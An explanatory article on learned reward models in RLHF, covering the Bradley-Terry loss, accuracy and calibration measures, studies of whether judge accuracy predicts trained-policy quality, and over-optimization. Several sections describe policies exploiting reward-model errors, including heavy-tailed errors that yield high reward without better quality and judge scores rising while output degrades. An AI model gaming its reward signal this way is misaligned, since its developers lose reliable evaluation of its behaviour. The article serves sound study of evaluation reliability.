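# Reliability of learned reward models as evaluators of language model outputs

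## What is a reward model, and what does its accuracy measure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares a language model's outputs. Developers use these judgments to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Reward models came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became known through the release of ChatGPT. Developers need them because many of the qualities people want in an answer, such as tact or harmlessness, are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. Where a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code, developers now often use the result of that check as the reward. For much of the rest, including safety, having people read every sample is too slow and expensive, so developers use a reward model instead.

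### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, the language model, called the "policy" in this step, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the policy's weights towards higher scores.

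OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind its InstructGPT models. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts.

The policy's training then has two terms that pull against each other:

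maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π generates, r the reward model's score, and π₀ a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that π₀ would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, used β = 0.05 in its main training runs. At that value, an answer that has become ten times as probable loses 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12, from its reward.

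*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing a policy that moves away from the old model. The penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the policy might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason implies that a reward model's scores are meaningful only within a certain region of text, and that training for higher scores tends to move the policy out of that region.

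### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a piece of statistics from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is e to the power of a reward r, that share becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

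where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model itself is usually a language model to which developers add a small final layer that puts out a single number. They train it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the reward model gives 1.8 to an answer that recommends blotting and cold water and 0.6 to one that recommends a hot iron. The model's predicted probability that a labeller prefers the cold-water answer is σ(1.8 − 0.6) = σ(1.2), or 77%. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. If the labeller preferred the hot-iron answer, the loss is −ln 0.23, or 1.46, and the gradient on the two scores is more than three times as large,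 because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller rejected.

Adding 5 to both scores does not change the predicted preference. OpenAI's team therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged 0. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A score of 1.8 may therefore mean different things on different prompts, which matters a great deal when someone uses the score to judge whether an answer is safe.

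The penalised objective also has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). If β is 0.05, the gap of 1.2 between the two laundry answers multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^24, or about 26 billion. The reward model predicts that almost a quarter of labellers would choose the iron, yet this policy would in practice never recommend it. Reward scales differ between models and real training usually stops well short of the exact solution, so the figure is only an illustration. In general, though, optimisation turns a mild preference into near certainty, even when that preference is an error.

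### How developers use the scores

The simplest use, best-of-n selection, involves no training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer's system keeps the one with the highest reward.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) train the policy by policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lower the probability of those that scored worse. PPO estimates the expected score with an additional learned network, the value model, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 0.2,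 0.6, 1.0 and 1.8 for four answers would become −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52. DeepSeek kept GRPO for its general-purpose model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), with the KL penalty and a limit on update size like PPO's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. They took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward, which gives

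r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. This leaves an implicit reward, which scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives an ordinary classification loss, so developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs without generating new answers during training. The policy's own probabilities still provide a reward model, and one can measure its accuracy in the same way as for any other.

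### Scalar models, generative models and guard classifiers

The reward model described so far, which outputs a single number, is a scalar reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that follows written instructions to judge outputs to a given prompt. It writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. Either kind can be a pairwise reward model, meaning one that developers train or use to choose the better of two outputs to the same prompt.

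A guard classifier is a safety judge (any model that labels or ranks outputs by harmfulness) that developers build solely for this purpose. It reads one text at a time and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", usually with a probability. This label is an absolute judgment of a single output, whereas a pairwise model only judges two outputs relative to each other.

Evidence on whether scalar or generative models judge better is mixed. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o beat every scalar model they tested on *RMB*, a benchmark with 49 kinds of real-world request. But they took their labels from GPT-4, a closely related model, which may have raised GPT-4o's score. Lambert thinks generative judges tend to trail scalar models on such tests. In tests by Malik and colleagues, a scalar model with only 8 billion parameters scored 84.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro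 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, prompted to act as judges, scored 79.5% and 76.5%. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the order may well have changed since.

### Three measures on ten comparisons

Suppose a test set has four prompts, A to D. Each has one answer labeled best and two or three labeled worse, which makes ten comparisons. "Confidence" in the table is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring answer in each comparison.

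| Comparison | Prompt | Reward of better answer | Reward of worse answer | Difference | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3.0 | 0.8 | +2.2 | 90% | yes |
| 2 | A | 3.0 | 1.6 | +1.4 | 80% | yes |
| 3 | A | 3.0 | 2.6 | +0.4 | 60% | yes |
| 4 | B | 1.5 | −0.7 | +2.2 | 90% | yes |
| 5 | B | 1.5 | 0.1 | +1.4 | 80% | yes |
| 6 | B | 1.5 | 3.7 | −2.2 | 90% | no |
| 7 | C | 0.9 | −1.3 | +2.2 | 90% | yes |
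| 8 | C | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 60% | yes |
| 9 | D | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.4 | 80% | yes |
| 10 | D | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 60% | no |

Preference accuracy is the share of labelled pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the labels. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The size of the differences does not affect the accuracy.

Best-of-n accuracy is a stricter measure. Zhou and colleagues count a prompt as a success only if the best answer outscores all of its rivals. Prompts A and C pass, while B and D each fail on one rival, so the accuracy is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Real models show a similar drop. On RMB's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4o ranked 81.5% of pairs correctly but identified the best answer in only 63.9% of lists. On the harmlessness prompts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 66.1% to 29.9%. RewardBench 2 mostly uses one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50%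 on pairs. Best-of-n accuracy is more informative for anyone who plans to keep only the top-scoring answer, because a single bad answer with an inflated score is enough to make the choice wrong.

Calibration measures how closely a judge's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. The table has four verdicts at 90% confidence, of which three are right (75%, a gap of 0.15). It has three at 80%, all right (a gap of 0.20), and three at 60%, of which two are right (67%, a gap of 0.07). The error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.14. Overall mean confidence is 78% and accuracy is 80%, so comparing only those averages would miss most of this error.

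Ranking and calibration can also change independently. Multiplying every reward in the table by ten leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so preference accuracy and best-of-n accuracy stay the same. But the probabilities all rise to 98% or more, and the calibration error increases to about 0.19.

One limit on what preference accuracy measures is that labellers disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If two labellers each independently side with the majority with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. On data of that kind, even a model that always picked the majority's answer would match an individual label about 84% of the time at best. An accuracy of 80% could therefore be close to the maximum on such data but mediocre on a dataset whose labels rest on checked facts.

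The other limit is that accuracy depends on which pairs are compared. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy for a given prompt and a given distribution over pairs of outputs, so a reward model has no single accuracy that holds across all prompts and pairs. Benchmarks draw their pairs from a fixed collection of models, whereas during training the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when these two sets of outputs differ substantially. More generally, a difference between the outputs a judge has to assess and those it was trained or tested on is called distribution shift.

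### Three jobs for one judge

Developers may hand the same reward model three rather different jobs, and preference accuracy describes only one of them well.

Ranking a fixed test set is the easiest task for a reward model. The answers existed before the model scored them, and nobody chose them for their high scores, so each mistake counts against only one pair.

When the reward model supplies the training reward, its verdicts shape the very outputs it will judge next. Comparisons 6 and 10 in the table each cost ten points of preference accuracy, but in training they are nothing alike. Comparison 10 is a near tie. In comparison 6 a bad answer scores 2.2 above the good one, and a policy that comes across answers of this type will learn to write more of them. What counts is whether the scores are right on the outputs towards which the training pushes the policy, which a test set from before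 the training may hardly contain. (Malik and colleagues did find that benchmark scores tracked the results of best-of-n selection much better than those of PPO.)

Certifying means declaring that a particular output is safe enough to send, or that a particular policy is safe enough to release. There is no second answer to compare with, so someone has to set a threshold. The judge's usefulness then depends on how many harmful outputs it passes and whether its stated confidence is reliable. A pairwise reward model is trained on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, and its training loss doesn't determine what score counts as safe.

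The first question about the reliability of reward models is why a judge can rank a fixed test set well but, when it supplies the training reward, produce worse text than its accuracy would suggest. This gap matters most in adversarial training, where one model learns to defeat another, and in self-play, where a model improves against copies of itself or other models that train with it, because both methods deliberately shift the outputs. The second question is whether a pairwise reward model that was co-trained with a policy can be relied on to certify outputs when a mistake would do harm. In co-training, developers update the reward model and the policy in turn or together so that each adapts to the other.

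## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, a, b and c, where a is better than b and b is better than c. One reward model ranks them b, a, c and another ranks them a, c, b. Each gets two of the three pairs right, so both have a preference accuracy of 67%. But a developer who keeps the top-scoring answer gets b from the first model and a from the second. The second model's error doesn't affect the result because it only swaps the two answers the developer discards.

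A third model might rank all three correctly but score them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Those scores are fine for picking the best of three, but much less useful to an algorithm that adjusts a policy in proportion to score differences, because the differences are tiny. Preference accuracy doesn't reflect either problem, and both arise even when the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains.

### Experiments from 2024

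Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy is expensive to test. It takes many reward models, a training run for each and some measure of true quality, and human judgments at that scale cost too much. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, therefore built a synthetic version of the problem. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each of the ten then served in turn as the reference judge, whose scores stood for true quality, while the other nine served as flawed reward models. For each of the 90 pairings they computed the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

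( J(π) − J(π₀) ) / ( J(π*) − J(π₀) )

Here J is the average score from the reference judge, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimised for the flawed reward model, and π* the policy optimised for the reference judge with the same settings. A value of 1 means that π scores as high as π* despite the reward model's errors.

Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-n selection and 0.61 under PPO. For safety prompts alone, accuracy on safety pairs correlated with the outcome at 0.69 and 0.53. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but two with nearly equal accuracy could give quite different results.

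Wen and colleagues also looked for test pairs that predict the outcome better. They sorted answers by true quality and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most informative pairs for PPO compared a top answer with a middling one, while those for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one. They attribute this to PPO pushing the policy further up the ranking, which makes it more important that the reward model can tell good answers from very good ones. Expected calibration error barely predicted the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

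Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Wen and colleagues work through the case in which the score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. They solve it numerically, but it also has a closed form. If ρ is the correlation between score and true quality, then

preference accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / 180°

and an answer that scores one point above average is, on average, ρ² points better in truth. At 75% accuracy half of any gain in score is real, at 80% about 65% of it is, and at 90% about 90%. A more accurate reward model would then always be the better choice. The measured results did not fit this picture. With one reference judge, true quality hardly fell however hard the selection pushed. With another, it fell for nearly every reward model, including some of similar accuracy to those in the first case. Real reward models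 evidently have errors with some structure, which optimisation can find.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claimed that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train small models from Google's T5 family to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Their reward models came from different points in training, so accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, from 49% to 69% for relevance and from 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three, the best policy came from a reward model somewhere in the middle of the range.

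This finding supports only limited conclusions. The judges that decided which policy was best were right only 77.8%, 69.6% and 70.9% of the time on the three tasks, within about a percentage point of the best reward models under test. Judges that err this often cannot show whether the last few points of reward model accuracy helped or hurt. The study also used only one dataset, with 3,853 training examples, and one reward model architecture. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting but did not test for it on other kinds of data. They found that the most useful reward models gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality.

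In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that better reward models and better starting policies improved results up to a point, after which further improvement in either made no difference. They trained ten reward models and ten starting policies from Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, varying the amount of training data to produce different levels of quality, and ran RLHF on the combinations. The resulting policies answered questions from the Stack Exchange sites, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

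To find out why, Lu and colleagues showed human annotators pairs of answers from two of the policies and compared the annotators' choices with the best reward model's scores. The annotators and the reward model disagreed on 35 to 40% of the pairs, even though the model had done well on the dataset's own answers to the same sort of question. Some of this mismatch is probably ordinary human disagreement, since OpenAI's contractors disagreed with one another on 27% of comparisons. Still, RLHF produced a better policy when the team removed the prompts that caused the mismatches. The filter relied on the new human labels, so a developer would need to collect such labels to get the same improvement.

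### How a perfectly accurate reward model can slow training down

The 2024 experiments showed that a reward model's accuracy was an unreliable guide to how well it trains a language model, but they did not establish why. In 2025, Razin and colleagues identified one mechanism, which involves the size of the gaps between the reward model's scores.

In the simplest case of policy-gradient training, each answer has its own adjustable logit, the number that a softmax function turns into a probability. Leaving out the KL penalty, the logit of answer y then changes at the rate

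π(y|x) · ( r(x, y) − average reward )

For example, a policy might give the answers *a*, *b* and *c* a probability of one third each. With the perfectly accurate scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, the average is 0.51, and the logit of *a* rises at a rate of 0.01 / 3, or about 0.003. If the model that ranks the answers *a*, *c*, *b* scores them 1.0, 0.5 and 0 in that order, the average is 0.5 and the logit of *a* rises at a rate of about 0.167, fifty times as fast. Training on this model wrongly pushes *b* below *c*, but the policy still reaches *a* much sooner.

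Razin and colleagues generalise this through the reward variance, which is the average of

( r(x, y) − average reward )²

over the answers that the policy itself would write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers. The size of these differences does not affect accuracy, so a reward model can have any combination of accuracy and variance.

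Their proof starts from an earlier result: in a language model that picks words through a softmax, the gradient of the expected reward shrinks along with the reward variance. That alone would only mean a slow start, since the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues therefore show that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly and the policy spends a long time on nearly flat ground. This gives a lower bound on training time. For the average reward to rise by a given amount takes a time at least proportional to

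(reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to any measure of reward, including true quality.

A highly accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, because it can rank the likely answers correctly while giving them nearly equal scores. Low accuracy does not necessarily slow training either. For example, a reward model might give one good answer a very high score and rank all the others backwards. With N possible answers, only a fraction 2/N of all pairs include the good one, so accuracy is close to zero when N is large. Yet the policy improves quickly if it already produces the good answer occasionally. The training time is at most proportional to 1 divided by that answer's initial probability.

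The variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model gives high scores only to a kind of answer that a policy almost never writes, all of that policy's answers get similar scores and it learns very little. Another policy that sometimes writes such answers will learn quickly from the same reward model. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

The last two results assume a separate logit for every possible answer, and all of them assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The results concern training speed, so they matter most when developers stop training early, as they often do. Variance also depends on scale, since multiplying a reward model's scores by a constant greater than one raises their variance. Razin and colleagues therefore put all the reward models in their experiments on a common scale, so that low variance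 reflects poor separation of the policy's answers and not just small units. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so low variance should be less of a problem there, but Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also held with GRPO.

Their main experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model, as the policy. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, was the reference judge. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training prompts whose answers came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

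| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

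The compressed model raised true quality more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a flawed reward model worked better than training directly on ArmoRM, which by definition makes no mistakes here. Later, the true quality of policies trained on flawed reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, between −0.28 and −0.51 depending on the test pairs. The negative sign means little because there are only seven reward models, and the two with perfect accuracy also have the lowest variances, one of them by design. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can change with the choice of reward models. The experiment does establish that accuracy isn't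 sufficient, and the table also shows why a public test set can mislead. The reward model that never saw the policy's answers scored highest of the five on UltraFeedback but lowest on the answers it would have to judge. Razin and colleagues found that models of this kind trained policies poorly.

A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The best reward model varied from one policy to the next. The reward model with the lowest score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it increased its own reward the most. But because it was inaccurate, true quality did not rise to match. A reward model therefore needs both accuracy and high reward variance.

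### Reasoning judges and story writing

Some judges only name the better of two texts, "A" or "B", without giving a numerical score, so reward variance cannot fully explain how well they train a language model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared answer-only judges, which name the better text immediately, with thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first.

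The task was creative writing. Raychev and colleagues trained a reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as better. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to label more pairs of human stories, and trained an answer-only and a thinking reward model on those labels at each of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only models were trained to imitate the correct verdicts, and the thinking models were trained with GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict.

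On held-out human stories, the thinking models agreed with the reference judge more often at every size. At 4 billion parameters, GRPO raised the thinking model's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. Two other methods of teaching it to reason reached only 60.7% and 64.7%.

Raychev and colleagues trained policies with an online form of DPO. The current policy writes two stories for a prompt, the reward model picks one, and the policy trains on that preference before writing new pairs. The reward model judges each pair in both orders, and training excludes pairs on which its verdicts cancel out. The researchers saved each policy's stories every ten steps and rated these snapshots by Elo, the chess rating system, with the reference judge deciding the matches. A 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning a match.

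Thinking judges were better at judging, but training with answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Positive numbers in the table show how far the answer-only judge's policy led, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Reward model size | Policy size | Lead at each run's peak | Lead over each run's best five snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 (189 to 343) |
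| 14B | 4B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 (134 to 257) |
| 1.7B | 4B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 1.7B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 (48 to 134) |
| 8B | 4B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 (−18 to 88) |
| 0.6B | 4B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 0.6B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |

The average lead at the peak is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two matches in three. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals come from resampling the recorded matches, so they reflect chance variation in the matches but not in training. Raychev and colleagues report only one training run per setting.

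In a separate set of matches, with policies and reward models all at 4 billion parameters, the policy with the trained answer-only judge peaked at 961 and the one with the trained thinking judge at 803. With off-the-shelf judges, which had not learned from the story labels, the order reversed, with 476 for answer-only and 542 for thinking. Across the eight matched settings, policies with thinking judges also lost more after their peak, falling 130 points on average by the end of training, compared with 60 for those with answer-only judges. In the 4-billion-parameter case, the thinking judge's rating of the policy kept rising during the decline, which is an instance of over-optimization.

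The seven-to-one result compares two training methods as well as two formats, so it cannot show that reasoning caused the harm. A smaller experiment keeps both the same by comparing a thinking judge with earlier versions of itself. Over 300 steps of GRPO training, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version from step 250 was less accurate than the final one, at 79.2%, but trained a better policy. This is only one comparison.

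Raychev and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither. The first is that GRPO rewarded the thinking judges only for their final verdicts, so they may have learned reasoning that reaches the right verdict on human stories but fails on the policy's stories. The second is that two judges with the same error rate can push the policy in different directions if they get different pairs wrong. In DPO, reversing a verdict changes the policy's update by β times the gradient of the log-probability margin between the two stories, and that gradient differs from pair to pair.

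A more troubling possibility is that the answer-only policies only looked better. The reference judge is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share biases with the answer-only reward models. Those biases might also affect its judgments more as the policy's stories grow less like the human ones. Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from both sides in two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. This result is inconclusive, and the second judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model. No person rated the stories. When the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line, and few readers would consider such repetition a sign of good writing.

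By the reference judge's standards, there is a clear gap between how well a model judges and how well it works as a training reward, but whether readers would prefer the answer-only stories is unknown.

### Evidence that accuracy does predict results

Only one of these studies had people judge the trained policies, and it found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better ones. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each scored every answer. For each model, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and another answer drawn from the ranking became the rejected one. Ordinary DPO on each set of pairs produced nine policies in total. The researchers then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and collected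 12,190 votes.

One study compared many ways of scoring a reward model in advance. Plain accuracy on pairs of answers from earlier Chatbot Arena votes best predicted how well the trained language model would perform, with a correlation of about 0.77. Giving more weight to the categories of prompt on which a reward model did worst raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a language model can exploit any weak spot during training. How well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 language models had almost no predictive value.

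This is good evidence, though from favourable conditions. The test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from the same website, so the accuracy test closely resembled the eventual use. Accuracy on RewardBench, by contrast, correlated negatively with the ratings of the policies trained with the same nine reward models. Those ratings were also close together, ranging from 1172 to 1216. The untrained model had 1178, and four of the nine policies ended slightly below it, including the one trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

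Malik and colleagues measured both uses of a reward model on a much larger scale. For best-of-n selection, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 candidate answers on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-n results.

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train one starting policy, Tulu 3, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that Tulu's developers had reached with DPO. It mattered more whether the reward model was built from the same language model as the policy. When it wasn't, results dropped sharply, and several of the top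 scorers on the benchmark hardly improved the policy at all. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove this effect. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt results, though less. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own setup instead of just downloading that model.

### What reconciles the results

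Much of the conflict comes from how far each method moves the policy's outputs from those in the accuracy test. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Frick and colleagues' version of DPO also used only answers written by the untrained model. In these settings the correlations are between 0.75 and 0.87. Under PPO and online DPO, the reward model must score new outputs after every update. The correlation falls to 0.61 there in Wen and colleagues' experiment, while Malik and colleagues find a plateau and Raychev and colleagues find a reversal. These figures come from different tasks and different sets of judges, so only the broad pattern is reliable. The comparison within Wen and colleagues' experiment is cleaner because it uses the same ten reward models in both settings.

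Large differences in reward model accuracy usually affect the policy. Among good reward models, however, where the errors lie, how widely the scores spread and whether the reward model shares a lineage with the policy can easily matter more than a few points of accuracy. Raising a thinking judge's accuracy from 60% to 83% raised its policy's peak from 542 to 803, but a judge with 79% accuracy did better than one with 82%. A developer can therefore use an accuracy test to discard bad reward models, but needs trial runs with the actual policy to pick the best of the good ones.

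Wen and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy test by using the policy's own outputs, but this raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.61 to 0.65 and lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64. One reason may be that their sampled answers, like those in Razin and colleagues' table, came from the policy before its training, and a trained policy produces different outputs. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct how often their reward models agreed with the reference judge as training went on, but they did not rely on the figures because their records did not identify the individual stories.

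## What happens to a fixed reward model when a language model is trained against it?

A fixed reward model can become less accurate as a policy is trained against it, because training changes the outputs it scores. An answer can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds of answer more common. The scores of the policy's answers therefore become too high on average, even if the reward model's errors on the test set average out to zero.

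### How selection favours errors

The simplest case is the one that Wen and colleagues worked through, in which the reward r is the sum of quality q and an independent, normally distributed error e. Let both have mean zero, with variances s² for quality and t² for error. Among answers that receive a given reward r, the probability density of quality is proportional to

exp( −q² / 2s² ) · exp( −(r − q)² / 2t² )

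The left factor makes exceptional quality unlikely, and the right factor makes large errors unlikely. Completing the square in q turns the product into a single normal curve, with mean

E[ q | r ] = r · s² / (s² + t²)

The share of the reward's variance that comes from quality is ρ², the squared correlation between reward and quality. Expected quality is ρ² times the reward, and the rest of the reward is error.

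If quality has a standard deviation of 0.8 and error has a standard deviation of 0.6, the reward has a standard deviation of 1, quality accounts for 64% of its variance, and the reward model ranks about 80% of random pairs correctly. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers, its reward averages 2.5, of which 1.6 is quality and 0.9 is error. With 10,000 answers, the reward averages 3.9, of which 2.5 is quality and 1.4 is error.

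The reward model also becomes worse at separating the candidates that remain. The top two of 100 answers differ in reward by 0.36 on average. With a gap of that size, the higher-scoring answer is better only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for random pairs.

Quality never falls in this model, since each extra point of reward still brings 0.64 points of quality. But quality can fall if a few errors are enormous. For example, suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and every score is exact, except that one answer in 1,000 gets an undeserved bonus of 10 points. A best-of-100 sample rarely includes such an answer, and the winner's quality averages 2.3. A best-of-2,000 sample usually includes at least one, which then wins, so the winner's quality averages only 0.9. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly with their size than any exponential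 curve, so a larger search can always find a rarer and larger error.

A KL penalty offers little protection against such errors. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 1% produces a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If rewards are normally distributed, that answer scores less than five standard deviations above the mean, and the change adds about 0.05 to the average reward. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the answer might score 1,000, and the same change adds 10. The other 99% of answers stay as they were, so average quality hardly changes.

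In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas, and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high quality. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

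### Measuring over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They reused OpenAI's InstructGPT setup but replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the reference judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the policy's score from the reference judge.

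In both cases the score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

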